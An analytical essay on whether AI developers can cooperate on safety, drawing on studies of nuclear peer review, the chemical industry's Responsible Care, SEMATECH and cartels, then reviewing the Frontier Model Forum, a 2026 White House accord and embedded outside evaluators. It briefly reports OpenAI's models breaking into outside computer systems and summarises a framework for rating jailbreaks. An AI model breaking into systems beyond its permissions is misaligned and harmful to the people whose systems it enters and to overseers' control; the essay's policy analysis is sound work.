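From the late 1990s, utilities sold 48 of the 103 US reactors to independent producers, which provides a rare test of how competition affects safety. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would cut corners, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) commissioned Bier, Joosten and colleagues to study how deregulation might affect safety.

Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, measured how safety changed at the reactors that utilities sold, then subtracted the change over the same period at reactors that stayed under price regulation. This method, difference-in-differences, removes effects common to both groups, such as those of new federal rules. INPO inspected both groups, so the study shows the effect of competition when INPO and the NRC were already in place.

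Safety improved at the sold reactors compared with the others. They had fewer fires, fewer serious enforcement actions and fewer initiating events, which are unplanned power changes that indicate a malfunction. Their workers also received less radiation. In a summary of the study, Hausman notes that the estimates are imprecise because unsafe events are rare. Safety improved even though the sold reactors were generating over 40 billion kilowatt-hours more each year, which one might expect to lead to more accidents. *Electricity Market Deregulation and Environmental Regulation* (2019) confirms the rise in output with data from more years.

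The evidence that competition improved safety is less secure. In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* (2019), Lei and Tsai corrected what they saw as problems in the data and methods used to study initiating events. The effect became much smaller, and it was no longer statistically significant when they used only data from before 2008 or left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman responded in a 2019 comment. Neither Hausman nor Lei and Tsai found that competition made plants more dangerous, but these events are so rare that a small decline in safety would be hard to detect.

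Hausman suggests that owners took more care because a working reactor was very profitable in an open market and earned nothing while it was shut. Place told Camacho that even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. An AI developer can face the opposite incentive, since it may earn more by releasing a model before finishing its tests. The study is therefore good evidence that competition doesn't always erode safety, but it offers little evidence about a race to be first.

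Hausman also warns that the result may depend on a regulator strong enough to close unsafe plants, and that owners who expect to close a plant soon have less reason to repair it. The data cannot directly measure the risk of a catastrophe, which matters most in both nuclear power and AI.

Reactor start-ups are a closer parallel to AI developers. The US Department of Energy set up a pilot programme to get new designs to sustain a nuclear reaction by 4 July 2026. Camacho found that in April only one of the nine participating companies belonged to INPO's supplier programme. Another, Oklo, hoped to join that year, while an adviser to Aalo Atomics said it was too early to commit fully. Scott Morris, a former NRC official, said newcomers were more likely to see INPO as red tape because they hadn't experienced its benefits.

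The start-ups also want to protect their designs, so INPO has been drawing up confidentiality agreements just to talk to some of them. Many are years away from selling electricity, and insurers may eventually push them to join, but for now INPO has the least influence over these companies, which are in the greatest hurry.

### The same idea with less leverage

After the 1986 Chernobyl accident, operators tried to extend peer review to the rest of the world by founding the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in Moscow in 1989. WANO now has about 130 members with some 460 reactors. INPO runs WANO's regional centre in Atlanta, and the two organisations use similar reviews.

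WANO has less power than INPO to make its members act on them. No single regulator or insurer backs it worldwide, and it has only about 420 employees. Place told Gallier that INPO's different staffing and resources give it additional capabilities, and that INPO has been helping WANO adopt continuous monitoring. WANO carried out its first peer review in 1992, made reviews mandatory in 2006 and had reviewed every commercial plant at least once by 2010. INPO, by comparison, was inspecting every American site every two years.

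Universal peer review was not enough to prevent the Fukushima accident in March 2011, when a tsunami flooded the plant and knocked out the power that cooled its reactors. WANO's reviews mostly examine how people run and maintain a plant, so they can miss dangers that come from its location or built-in protections. Even peers who are frank with one another can overlook a risk that none of them takes seriously. After the accident, WANO set up 12 projects to improve safety. INPO was still filling gaps in 2024, when it issued a new standard on defences against external events.

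WANO is also vulnerable to conflict between governments. Place told Gallier that several utilities moved from its Moscow centre to the one in Paris because of the war in Ukraine. INPO says in the NRC report that American export controls have limited what it can share abroad. Still, some Chinese plants belong to the Atlanta centre, so operators in rival countries can cooperate on safety. Such cooperation would probably be harder for AI developers, whose governments see AI as a source of military and economic power.

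### Which of INPO's conditions does AI share?

The oil industry has had difficulty copying INPO because it has many more companies and projects than nuclear power, its technology varies more, and its executives worry about revealing proprietary techniques, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety*. Collective action by oil companies also raises antitrust concerns that trouble regulated utilities less, according to the *Oil & Gas Journal*.

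Frontier AI has one clear advantage over oil, which is that it has so few leading developers that their chief executives could easily meet in one room, as the nuclear executives do. As in nuclear power, the companies hold much of the expertise, so a government regulator would have good reason to want their help.

AI developers also have some stake in one another's safety, since a serious accident at one could lead to restrictions on all of them. But this shared interest is weaker than in nuclear power. After a smaller failure at one AI company, customers might switch to its rivals, so the rivals would have less reason to lend the company staff or warn it of a problem.

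Inspection by peers would also be harder in AI, because an inspector from a rival laboratory might learn how to build a better model, whereas one from another utility might learn a better way to maintain a pump. An AI body would probably have to rely on its own staff or outside evaluators, and so would lose some of the exchange of ideas that makes INPO's visits useful to both sides. It would also need to work faster, because a developer can release several new models in the two years between INPO's inspections. And AI has no agreed equivalent of automatic shutdowns or radiation doses, which nuclear operators can count and compare long before a disaster.

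AI developers also don't face the two strongest outside pressures on nuclear operators. They don't need a federal licence to release a model in the United States, so no regulator can revoke one, and they don't depend on a mutual insurer that could refuse to cover them. Above all, INPO rarely had to ask its members to choose between safety and income. It sometimes persuaded a utility to shut down a plant temporarily, but better-run plants produced more electricity and made more money. An AI developer that agreed to slow down would give up income and might lose its lead.

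## Statistical studies of chemical, semiconductor and price-fixing agreements

Every American nuclear operator joined INPO, but only some chemical and semiconductor companies joined their industry bodies, so economists can compare members with non-members. These comparisons can mislead because companies choose whether to join. Suppose members of a pollution programme cut their emissions by 4 per cent a year while non-members cut theirs by 6 per cent. The programme may have made its members complacent, or companies with old plants that were hard to clean up may have been keener to join. Conversely, a programme that attracts companies already planning to clean up will look effective even if it does nothing.

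Economists call this problem selection. They can compare each company with itself before and after it joined, which removes lasting differences between companies but reveals little if few companies join or leave during the study. They can also use an instrumental variable, something that makes a company more likely to join but doesn't otherwise affect the outcome. They can then attribute any difference in outcomes caused by that variable to membership. Nobody can fully prove that an instrument has no other effect, so these estimates are only as credible as that assumption.

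### A chemical programme without penalties

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. Industry polls found that Americans, except those living within a few miles of a plant, did not distinguish between chemical companies. Between 1980 and 1990 the share with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent. The Chemical Manufacturers Association responded with Responsible Care, which its members ratified in October 1989.

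All of the association's roughly 180 members had to adopt ten principles and six codes of practice covering pollution, plant safety, transport and other matters. The codes required companies to have certain procedures but did not limit how much they could pollute. A company could meet the requirement for "ongoing reduction" of waste by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress, and its chief executive signed the report. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it never did.

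King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, followed 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They used a federal register of toxic emissions and weighted 246 chemicals by how dangerous they were. They then compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business.

Large companies, well-known companies and those that made mostly chemicals were more likely to belong to the programme, presumably because they had the most to lose from the industry's bad name. Companies that polluted more than similar companies were also more likely to belong. After the programme began, members reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members did. The gap was about a ninth of the typical variation in companies' yearly progress. When King and Lenox compared each company with itself over time, they could no longer distinguish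 the gap from zero, but this test was weak because few companies had joined or left.

Their comparison with the years before 1990 is more informative. Non-members' annual rate of emissions cuts rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by less than 2. The difference remained when King and Lenox compared each company with its own earlier performance. They suggest that the programme may have led non-members to improve more than members, perhaps by drawing campaigners' attention to companies that had not joined.

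Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used instrumental variables to deal with selection in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*. Federal rules forced some plants to cut hazardous air pollutants. A company with many such plants had less to lose by joining Responsible Care, since it had to clean them up anyway. If the rules forced Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, for example, it might join the programme, which would then also apply to its plant in Louisiana. The required cleanup in New Jersey shouldn't otherwise affect pollution in Louisiana, unless Dow used what it learned at one plant to clean up the other.

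Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found that companies with more trouble cutting pollution were more likely to join, so simply comparing members with non-members makes the programme look worse than it was. They corrected for this and still found no reduction in pollution. Their early analysis of 2,735 plants between 1988 and 2001 found either no effect or an increase of 7 to 9 per cent in members' toxic air pollution per employee. Their final analysis, of 3,278 plants, found that membership increased toxic pollution by 15.9 per cent. Pollution at the average plant was falling by 4 per cent a year, so the increase was equivalent to about four years of that decline.

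### Why members could relax

Companies that share a reputation are tempted to free ride, which means benefiting from others' efforts without making their own. Like the nuclear precaution that saved other operators more than it saved its owner, a clean-up mostly benefits the rest of the industry, so a company may skip it. Lenox (2004) notes in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that when self-regulation fails, the harm often falls on the industry as a whole rather than on the company at fault.

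Membership can make the problem worse. If outsiders can't tell which members are keeping their promises, a polluter can join to improve its reputation and then make less effort because campaigners are leaving it alone. King and Lenox call this a smoke screen. They also point out that an association formed to protect a reputation can do so by changing what people think instead of what its members do. Fishermen who share an overfished lake can't solve their problem this way, because they need the fish to recover.

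Some companies may still do their share. A company as large as Du Pont had so much at stake in the chemical industry's reputation that it might have gained from cleaning up even if others did not. A leading AI developer could be in a similar position, since a public backlash against AI would hurt it more than it would hurt a small rival. But a developer that holds back also loses business to competitors, which the Du Pont argument doesn't account for.

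### Accidents may have fallen

Responsible Care may have done better on safety. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) counted the accidents at 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001 that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital. Members' plants had 1.59 such accidents a year per 100 plants, compared with 1.12 at other plants. But when they used the hazardous-pollutant rules as an instrument for membership, they estimated that membership had prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, a reduction of 69 per cent.

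That estimate is probably too high. The model in Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's slides, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, predicts that members would have had 4.31 accidents per 100 plants without the programme, almost four times the rate at other companies' plants. The effect is also statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level, a looser standard than most economists prefer. When Finger and Gamper-Rabindran instead matched members' plants with similar ones outside the programme, the reduction was 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, or about 30 per cent of what members would otherwise have had. This result is easier to believe, although matching cannot account for differences that researchers don't observe.

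Finger and Gamper-Rabindran give a good reason why the programme might reduce accidents but not pollution. Preventing accidents lowers a company's insurance and liability costs, and managers can achieve a lot just by paying attention. Workers also want a safe plant. Cutting pollution, however, often means buying equipment or redesigning a process, with little financial return. Similarly, an AI industry body might easily persuade developers to protect their models from theft, which also protects their business, but find it much harder to persuade them to delay a profitable release.

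### What outside certification changed

In 2005, the association tried to make Responsible Care more credible by requiring members to hire independent auditors. Members had until the end of 2007 to complete their first audits and had to renew their certificates every three years. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared changes in emissions at members' and non-members' plants, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, and found no statistically discernible effect of certification.

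An earlier draft, *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013), found that emissions fell at about the same percentage rate at members' plants as at others. Average emissions fell by about 58,000 pounds more at members' plants, but that comparison could mislead because those plants had started with much higher emissions. The draft also found some signs of improvement among members in 2009 and 2010, so certification may have needed more time to work.

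Accidents did not clearly change either. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) studied 1,136 plants over the same years and found no significant effect on the frequency or severity of accidents. Serious accidents are rare, though, so a modest improvement would be hard to detect.

The independent auditors confirmed that a company had a system for setting and reviewing environmental goals, not that its emissions were low or falling. Certification also had less left to achieve by 2002, when laws and regulations covered 75 per cent of the programme's original activities, up from 13 per cent in 1988.

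Certification of this kind is sometimes useful. Vidovic and colleagues' draft describes two careful studies of ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, in which certified plants cut their pollution more than others did. The association modelled its own certification on ISO 14001, and both certify management systems rather than emissions. The results may differ because companies chose ISO 14001 when they already wanted to improve. That would bring back the selection problem, although both studies tried to correct for it.

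### Semiconductor companies that shared research

American semiconductor companies set up the research consortium SEMATECH in 1987 to win a race against Japanese companies, which had been taking over the world market. Fourteen companies, including Intel, IBM and Texas Instruments, agreed to develop better ways of making chips, and the Defense Department paid about half of the $200 million annual budget. Each company contributed 1 per cent of its chip sales, up to $15 million a year. More than half of the 400 technical staff were on loan from the members, which could still do as much research of their own as they liked.

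*High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996) describes how such a body could, in theory, raise or lower its members' research spending. Companies tend to underinvest in research that also benefits their rivals, and a consortium could commit them to paying for more of it. But members could also share results to avoid duplicating experiments, which would reduce their total spending.

Irwin and Klenow used the accounts of 71 companies, including six of SEMATECH's 14 members, from 1970 to 1993. Members' research spending rose from 10.5 to 11.4 per cent of sales after SEMATECH began, while non-members' rose from 7.4 to 11.3 per cent. After accounting for each company's usual spending, its age and industry-wide changes, they estimated that membership reduced research spending by between 1.0 and 1.8 per cent of sales. A reduction of 1.4 per cent of sales would mean that members spent about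 $300 million a year less than they otherwise would have, enough to lower the whole industry's research spending by 9 per cent.

Their model shows how much duplication this would imply. If 14 companies of equal size each pay 1 per cent of sales and the government doubles the total, the consortium's budget equals 28 per cent of one member's sales. Suppose each dollar of that budget replaces k dollars of a member's own research. Each member then saves 28k − 1 per cent of its sales after paying its dues. A saving of 1.4 per cent means k is about 0.09, so each dollar SEMATECH spent replaced about 9 cents of research at each member, or $1.20 across all 14. Without the government's half of the budget, the saving would have been only about 0.2 per cent of sales, so most of the financial benefit to members came from the subsidy.

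*SEMATECH Revisited*, a later study by Flamm and Wang, used Irwin and Klenow's data but could not reproduce many of their results. One estimated reduction of 1.04 percentage points shrank to 0.01, although another, of 1.53 points, came out the same. Twelve of the 71 companies didn't make semiconductors, while all six SEMATECH members were large producers with a broad range of chips. The estimates remained unstable after the study added more companies and five more years of data. Flamm and Wang cautiously concluded that SEMATECH had probably reduced its members' research spending somewhat.

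They also showed that sharing research can increase spending. Suppose two companies must each complete the same three preliminary projects before starting different final projects. Neither will begin if the preliminary work is too expensive to do alone, but if they split the cost, both may find their final projects worthwhile and spend more on research in total.

### Less spending is not a slower race

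SEMATECH is direct evidence that competitors can join a body that changes how much they spend on research. A fall in spending doesn't establish that their progress slowed, however, because they may only have stopped duplicating work. Suppose two laboratories each spend 100, including 30 on identical experiments. If they run those experiments together and split the cost, each spends 85 and they learn just as much as before. If a rule instead limits each to 85 and they share nothing, they learn less.

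Efficiency is the better explanation in SEMATECH's case. Its members never agreed to hold back, and from 1992 the consortium aimed to significantly shorten the time between generations of technology. Flamm (2009), in *Economic Impacts of International R&D Coordination*, describes a marked acceleration in semiconductor technology from the mid-1990s. SEMATECH may not have caused it, and Irwin and Klenow's estimates of SEMATECH's effect on productivity were too imprecise to be useful. But there is no sign that cooperation slowed the industry.

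An AI body that pooled safety testing could have a similar effect. Developers would no longer have to build the same tests separately, and could put the time and money they saved into making their models more capable. Pooling might still be worthwhile if the shared tests were better than each developer's own. But to slow the race, the body would also need to limit how its members use the savings.

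SEMATECH also shows how a body can attract members without forcing them to join. At first, members had exclusive use of new equipment for a year. After complaints from other companies, SEMATECH ended this rule in 1991 but still let members buy the equipment first. Intel, which paid about $17 million a year, believed it had saved $200–300 million from better production. Three members left in 1992 and 1993, complaining that too much money was going to equipment makers, but most of the others kept paying after the government subsidy ended in 1996. Small companies often stayed out because of the cost.

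### How long price-fixing agreements last

Price-fixing cartels resemble a pacing agreement more closely, because their members agree to hold back, selling less to keep prices high. As in the earlier model of price agreements, each company is tempted to cheat, and in theory the threat of a price war deters it.

Economists Margaret Levenstein and Valerie Suslow reviewed the evidence on cartels in *What Determines Cartel Success?* (2006). Cartels lasted about five years on average, but many collapsed within a year, others survived for five to ten years, and some lasted for decades. Disputes over how to divide the gains affected almost every cartel in their case studies and ended about a quarter of the agreements. Secret cheating was much less likely to end a cartel, and was a smaller problem than the theory might suggest.

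Cartels that lasted often had an organisation that could collect members' sales figures and adjust the agreement when conditions changed. In the citric acid cartel of the early 1990s, a company that sold more than its share had to buy from those that had sold less. This made cheating less profitable without starting a price war. Compensating a careful rival works in much the same way in the simple race models.

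In *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (2011), Levenstein and Suslow studied 81 international cartels. Those with a compensation scheme were less likely to break up, while those that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to. Retaliation may not have caused the breakups, since a cartel that is already failing has more cheats to punish. Still, the finding gives some reason to doubt that an industry body becomes stable by threatening its members with an all-out race.

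New competitors were one of the biggest threats to cartels. High prices attract companies outside the agreement, and the cartel must either lose customers to them or lower its prices. The vitamin C cartel broke down in 1995 after Chinese producers took a growing share of the market. AI developers that slowed down together would create a similar opening for outsiders, although building a frontier model takes far more money and computing power than most new competitors have.

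These cartels are an imperfect guide to an open industry body. Most modern evidence comes from cartels that the authorities caught, which may differ from those that were never found. Prosecution ended many of them, so their lifespans partly reflect how quickly the authorities found them. Secrecy also weakens an agreement, because members can't sue a cheat or openly hire inspectors. An AI body with government approval could do both. Some of Levenstein and Suslow's older cases were legal, which makes them more comparable, but they covered goods such as steel and potash, whose output is much easier to measure than progress in AI.

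Cartel members earn more as soon as they hold back, because customers pay higher prices, whereas AI developers who held back would lose income. So although an open AI body would have better tools than a cartel, its members would have less reason to stay.

### Sanctions, verification and entry

Responsible Care asked its members for costly restraint, had no penalties that they feared and did not reduce pollution. SEMATECH managed with few sanctions because it gave its members something they wanted. King and Lenox compare Responsible Care with INPO and suggest that outsiders should impose the sanctions, because an association's members may use them against competitors. The Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* likewise finds that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation. The cartel evidence also indicates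 that penalties should be limited and predictable, and that paying members who keep to the agreement may work better than retaliating against those who break it.

Verification helps when it measures what members have agreed to limit. Cartels counted sales because their members had promised to restrict sales. Responsible Care's auditors checked procedures, and emissions did not noticeably change. For a pacing agreement, inspectors would have to measure how quickly members' models were improving and how much computing power members were using for training. Certifying that a developer has a safety policy would be closer to Responsible Care's checks of procedures.

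Companies that stay out of an agreement matter most when its members give something up. Companies outside SEMATECH could not undo its benefits, and those outside Responsible Care cut pollution faster than its members. But companies outside a cartel can destroy it by selling what its members hold back. An AI industry body could face both situations. It could share safety research even if some developers didn't join, but an agreement to slow down would need to include any company close enough to the frontier to take the lead.

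## What AI developers have done together so far

Since 2023, frontier developers have shared warnings, written joint guidance and signed public pledges, but they haven't agreed to limit how fast any of them advances. Some have also changed their practices, most clearly by letting outside evaluators work inside their companies. It is hard to say how much of this came from cooperation, because the latest promises came during a run of security failures that gave each company its own reasons to be more careful.

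### The Frontier Model Forum

The industry's main standing body is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. In May 2024, the Forum announced that Amazon and Meta had joined. To join, a company must show that it can build or deploy frontier models, has a record of safety work and intends to contribute. All six members have a seat on the board, so the companies run the body that would write any rules for them.

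The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) describes three tasks: identifying good practice, supporting research and helping companies share information. None involves inspecting or penalising members. Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, was not a member when the report came out in December 2025. The companies that the Forum quoted in support of new guidance in November 2026 did not include xAI, although they did not include Meta either.

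The Forum is also small. Its revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. That $3 million would come to $8,000 per employee at INPO, the nuclear operators' inspection body. The Forum's members and several philanthropists also support a separate $12 million research fund, which has paid for work such as a test of whether AI models can help people troubleshoot experiments with viruses.

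In March 2025, the Forum's members signed an agreement to share three kinds of information: weaknesses in their models' safeguards, threats such as attempts to steal a model, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. City AM's *US AI firms team up to avoid another Deepseek moment* reports that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have also used the Forum to warn one another about distillation, in which a rival trains a cheaper model on the outputs of an expensive one. This is the best evidence that the Forum has changed what its members do, since competitors don't usually tell each other about attacks on their products. But each company earns more when nobody can copy its models. AI developers have cooperated most readily where safety also protects their business, as did the chemical companies, which may have prevented accidents but didn't cut pollution.

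The Frontier Model Forum's publications could eventually support stricter rules. Its *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* describes a common way to rate jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. Assessors score how much capability a jailbreak unlocks, how wide a range of tasks it covers, and how easy it is to discover and use. Until now, two companies could disagree about how serious the same jailbreak was. The Forum still has to test whether different assessors reach similar ratings, and it is taking public comments until 21 December 2026. A company that finds a severe jailbreak in its own model can still decide for itself how to respond.

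### Scores on earlier promises

In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made voluntary commitments to the White House on eight subjects, including outside testing and the protection of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored each company against a detailed rubric, based on its public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was just over 50 per cent. For protecting model weights, the average was 17 per cent, and eleven companies scored zero.

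A company that guarded its weights well but said nothing about it would also have scored zero, so these figures measure disclosure better than conduct. A high score also doesn't mean that the promise made a difference. OpenAI says it began letting outsiders test early versions of its models with GPT-4, which it released in March 2023, four months before it promised the White House such testing.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, has a panel of experts grade companies on their safety practices. In its summer 2025 index, Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+, followed by OpenAI with a C and Google DeepMind with a C−. No company got more than a D for its plans to control much more capable systems. Meta, a member of the Forum, and xAI, which is not a member, both got a D overall. The Forum evidently didn't require its members to do much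 better than that, though two companies are too few to determine the effect of membership.

Some of the evidence behind such grades comes from the companies themselves. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI named the government institutes and independent laboratories that had tested its o3 model before release. It gave them both early versions and final candidates. These facts about its conduct can be checked, but they don't show what OpenAI would have done if a tester had found something alarming.

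### Anthropic's dropped promise to pause

Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, Anthropic committed to stop training more capable models if it lacked adequate safeguards for them, whatever its rivals did. It dropped that commitment in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that stopping while competitors raced ahead wouldn't help anyone. In the new policy, Anthropic made the same argument on safety grounds, saying that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace.

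According to Time, Anthropic retained a narrower promise to delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. This resembles Fudenberg and Koh's example, in which the leader gains by pausing alone only when the danger is high enough.

The decision fits the prediction that a developer won't accept the worst payoff in the table, the 0 for taking care while its rival rushes. But it is a weak test of that prediction, because a company that found its promise too burdensome to keep would have given the same explanation. To tell these motives apart, one would have to see what Anthropic did if its rivals also offered to stop.

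### From employees to chief executives

Five months later, Kaplan signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by employees of frontier AI companies. Its website lists 1,171 signatories, though news reports give slightly different totals. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. According to the statement, competitive pressure stops any company or country from slowing down alone, and the world lacks the tools to slow everyone down together. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

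The statement's signatories asked nothing of their own employers. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote in a comment that he would like laboratories to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. He also said that the statement helped to establish common knowledge, which is the best reason to think it mattered. When the heads of research at rival companies sign the same text, each learns that the others are worried too. In a stag hunt, that can raise the trust that cooperation depends on, even before anyone acts.

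The government was meanwhile working on a voluntary scheme to vet new models before release. It reviewed the plan with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others in August but didn't intend to publish it, as Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. A secret scheme might improve safety at the companies that take part, but it does less to reassure a rival outside it, who can't see what they have agreed to.

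On 12 September, Amodei published an essay arguing that developers needed to control the pace of frontier AI development. Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis agreed in brief replies the same day, and Hassabis added that the details still needed work. Berkowitz reported that David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, Sacks wrote, their declarations would prove to be an attempt to shape regulation in their own favour.

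OpenAI took two steps that month at some cost to its business. It postponed selling shares to the public because, Altman said, it had too much safety work to do, and on 28 September it halted the release of a new model over safety concerns. Altman said the next day that the company was pacing itself and sometimes chose not to train a model at all, as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

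The halted rollout is the closest thing to pacing in this record, but OpenAI had other reasons for caution. Its models had recently broken into outside computer systems, and on 29 September The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the break-ins began. OpenAI might well have held back the model even if no rival had talked about slowing down.

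### The White House accord

On 29 September, six companies agreed to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence at a lunch with President Trump. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had the idea after talking to House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner for China's president, according to *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026). He circulated a draft before the lunch, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang helped gather support. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reported that Microsoft and Amazon attended but didn't sign.

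The accord's membership differs from the Forum's:

| Company | Member of the Forum, December 2025 | Signed the accord |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon, Microsoft | Yes | No |
| Nvidia, SpaceX (xAI) | No | Yes |

It therefore brought in xAI, the most important American developer outside the Forum, and Nvidia, which designs the chips that most of the others use. Chip supply would be a powerful way to enforce a pacing agreement, but the accord does not involve using it.

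*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's terms. Companies should monitor what their models can do during training and after release, including whether they could help with cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons. They should also make sure that models don't break into systems. An internal team and an independent outside auditor or evaluator should both check that these controls work. An independent committee of the board should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

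The accord mentions that it may later make sense to turn these steps into law. For now, it creates no legal duties and contains no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding". Rugaber and colleagues point out that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised to. None of the steps limits the speed of development, so a developer could comply with all of them and still double its rate of progress. Trump said the same day that he would never stifle the technology's growth.

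In one respect, the accord starts ahead of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme, whose members assessed themselves for some 16 years before they had to hire independent auditors. But those auditors checked procedures instead of emissions, and pollution didn't noticeably change. AI auditors could do much the same. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, notes that the accord doesn't define who may carry out an assessment, what makes an assessor independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could hire the firm that designed its controls, or agree on a scope so narrow that it excludes the main risks. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI audits and would profit from stricter rules, but the accord's text does leave these points undefined.

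Nine weeks after the signing, the companies met the government's AI task force and agreed on deadlines. By 31 December 2026, each is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that each company will also aim to have its board committee meet by the same date to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

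These deadlines are the first simple check on whether the accord changes what companies do. OpenAI and Anthropic already had outside evaluators, so they might meet the requirement without doing anything more. Better evidence will be whether companies that had none hire one, whom they choose, and what they let that evaluator see.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September, Amodei promised outside evaluators access, and Altman said OpenAI would match it. ABC News reported that this access included offices, badges and company laptops. Anthropic then announced its arrangements in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), and OpenAI announced its own in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026).

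| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six staff of METR | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each evaluator |
| Who decides what to publish | METR; Anthropic has no veto | Each evaluator |
| What the company can hold back | Narrow redactions | Confidential information; it can also request delays |

Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. Neither arrangement lets evaluators stop a training run or a release.

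Participating developers had already let METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, use their most capable internal models and read the models' unedited reasoning for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). They also gave METR private information about how they monitored AI inside the company and how fast that AI was improving. Each developer then approved which private information METR could disclose. The October terms are a real change in conduct from that exercise. Anthropic can remove narrow passages from METR's reports but can't block a report, and METR's staff are at Anthropic continuously, not just for one assessment.

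The timing and Altman's own words suggest that OpenAI acted because Anthropic had. The two companies had also cooperated directly before. VentureBeat's *OpenAI-Anthropic cross-tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* describes how they tested each other's models in 2025 and published the results. But OpenAI also had its own security failures to answer for, and by November it had signed an accord that required it to have an outside auditor or evaluator anyway. Anthropic's example, the security failures and the accord could each have been enough to prompt OpenAI to act.

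If one company was matching the other, cooperation spread as it does in a stag hunt, where one player goes first and another follows. Anthropic could go first because the step hardly affected its lead. Matching may work less well for a step that sets a company back more, such as leaving computing power idle for a month, because the first company would fall behind while it waited to see whether anyone followed. Without a common standard, each company also wrote its own terms. OpenAI chose more evaluators than Anthropic but gave itself more say over what they examine and when they publish.

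Embedded evaluators would help with pacing mainly by shortening the monitoring lag, as Fudenberg and Koh suggest. Developers have not agreed on a pace for the evaluators to check. The evaluators also report to the public, so rivals learn only what is published, and any delay in publication that OpenAI obtains adds to the lag. Still, METR now works inside two of the leading developers, which would make any agreement between them much easier to monitor.

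Evaluators have grown faster than the Forum, the industry's own body. By August 2026, METR had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, more than twenty times the Forum's annual revenue. METR also disclosed two security incidents that year. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and later probed METR's systems, though METR believes they reached no sensitive information. A developer deciding how much to show an evaluator has to consider whether the evaluator can keep that information safe.

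### Did the race slow down?

*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes how the race continued on the day of the accord. OpenAI launched a series of products, including a personal assistant, meant to let AI act more independently. Despite delaying its public offering, it was also seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. In its leaked prospectus, the document a company prepares before selling shares, Anthropic laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned investors that its technology could pose catastrophic or existential risks.

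Developers kept introducing new models. Google presented Gemini 4 Argon in October, and by November customers could use OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Progress before release had also sped up. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), METR used OpenAI's figures on how well its base models predict unseen text. By that measure, progress since early 2026 had been about seven times as fast as from 2022 to 2025.

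There was no slowdown large enough for customers to notice, but the September declarations may still have had an effect. The acceleration began months earlier, and companies had probably started work on the autumn's models before the end of summer. Without the declarations, there might have been even more releases.

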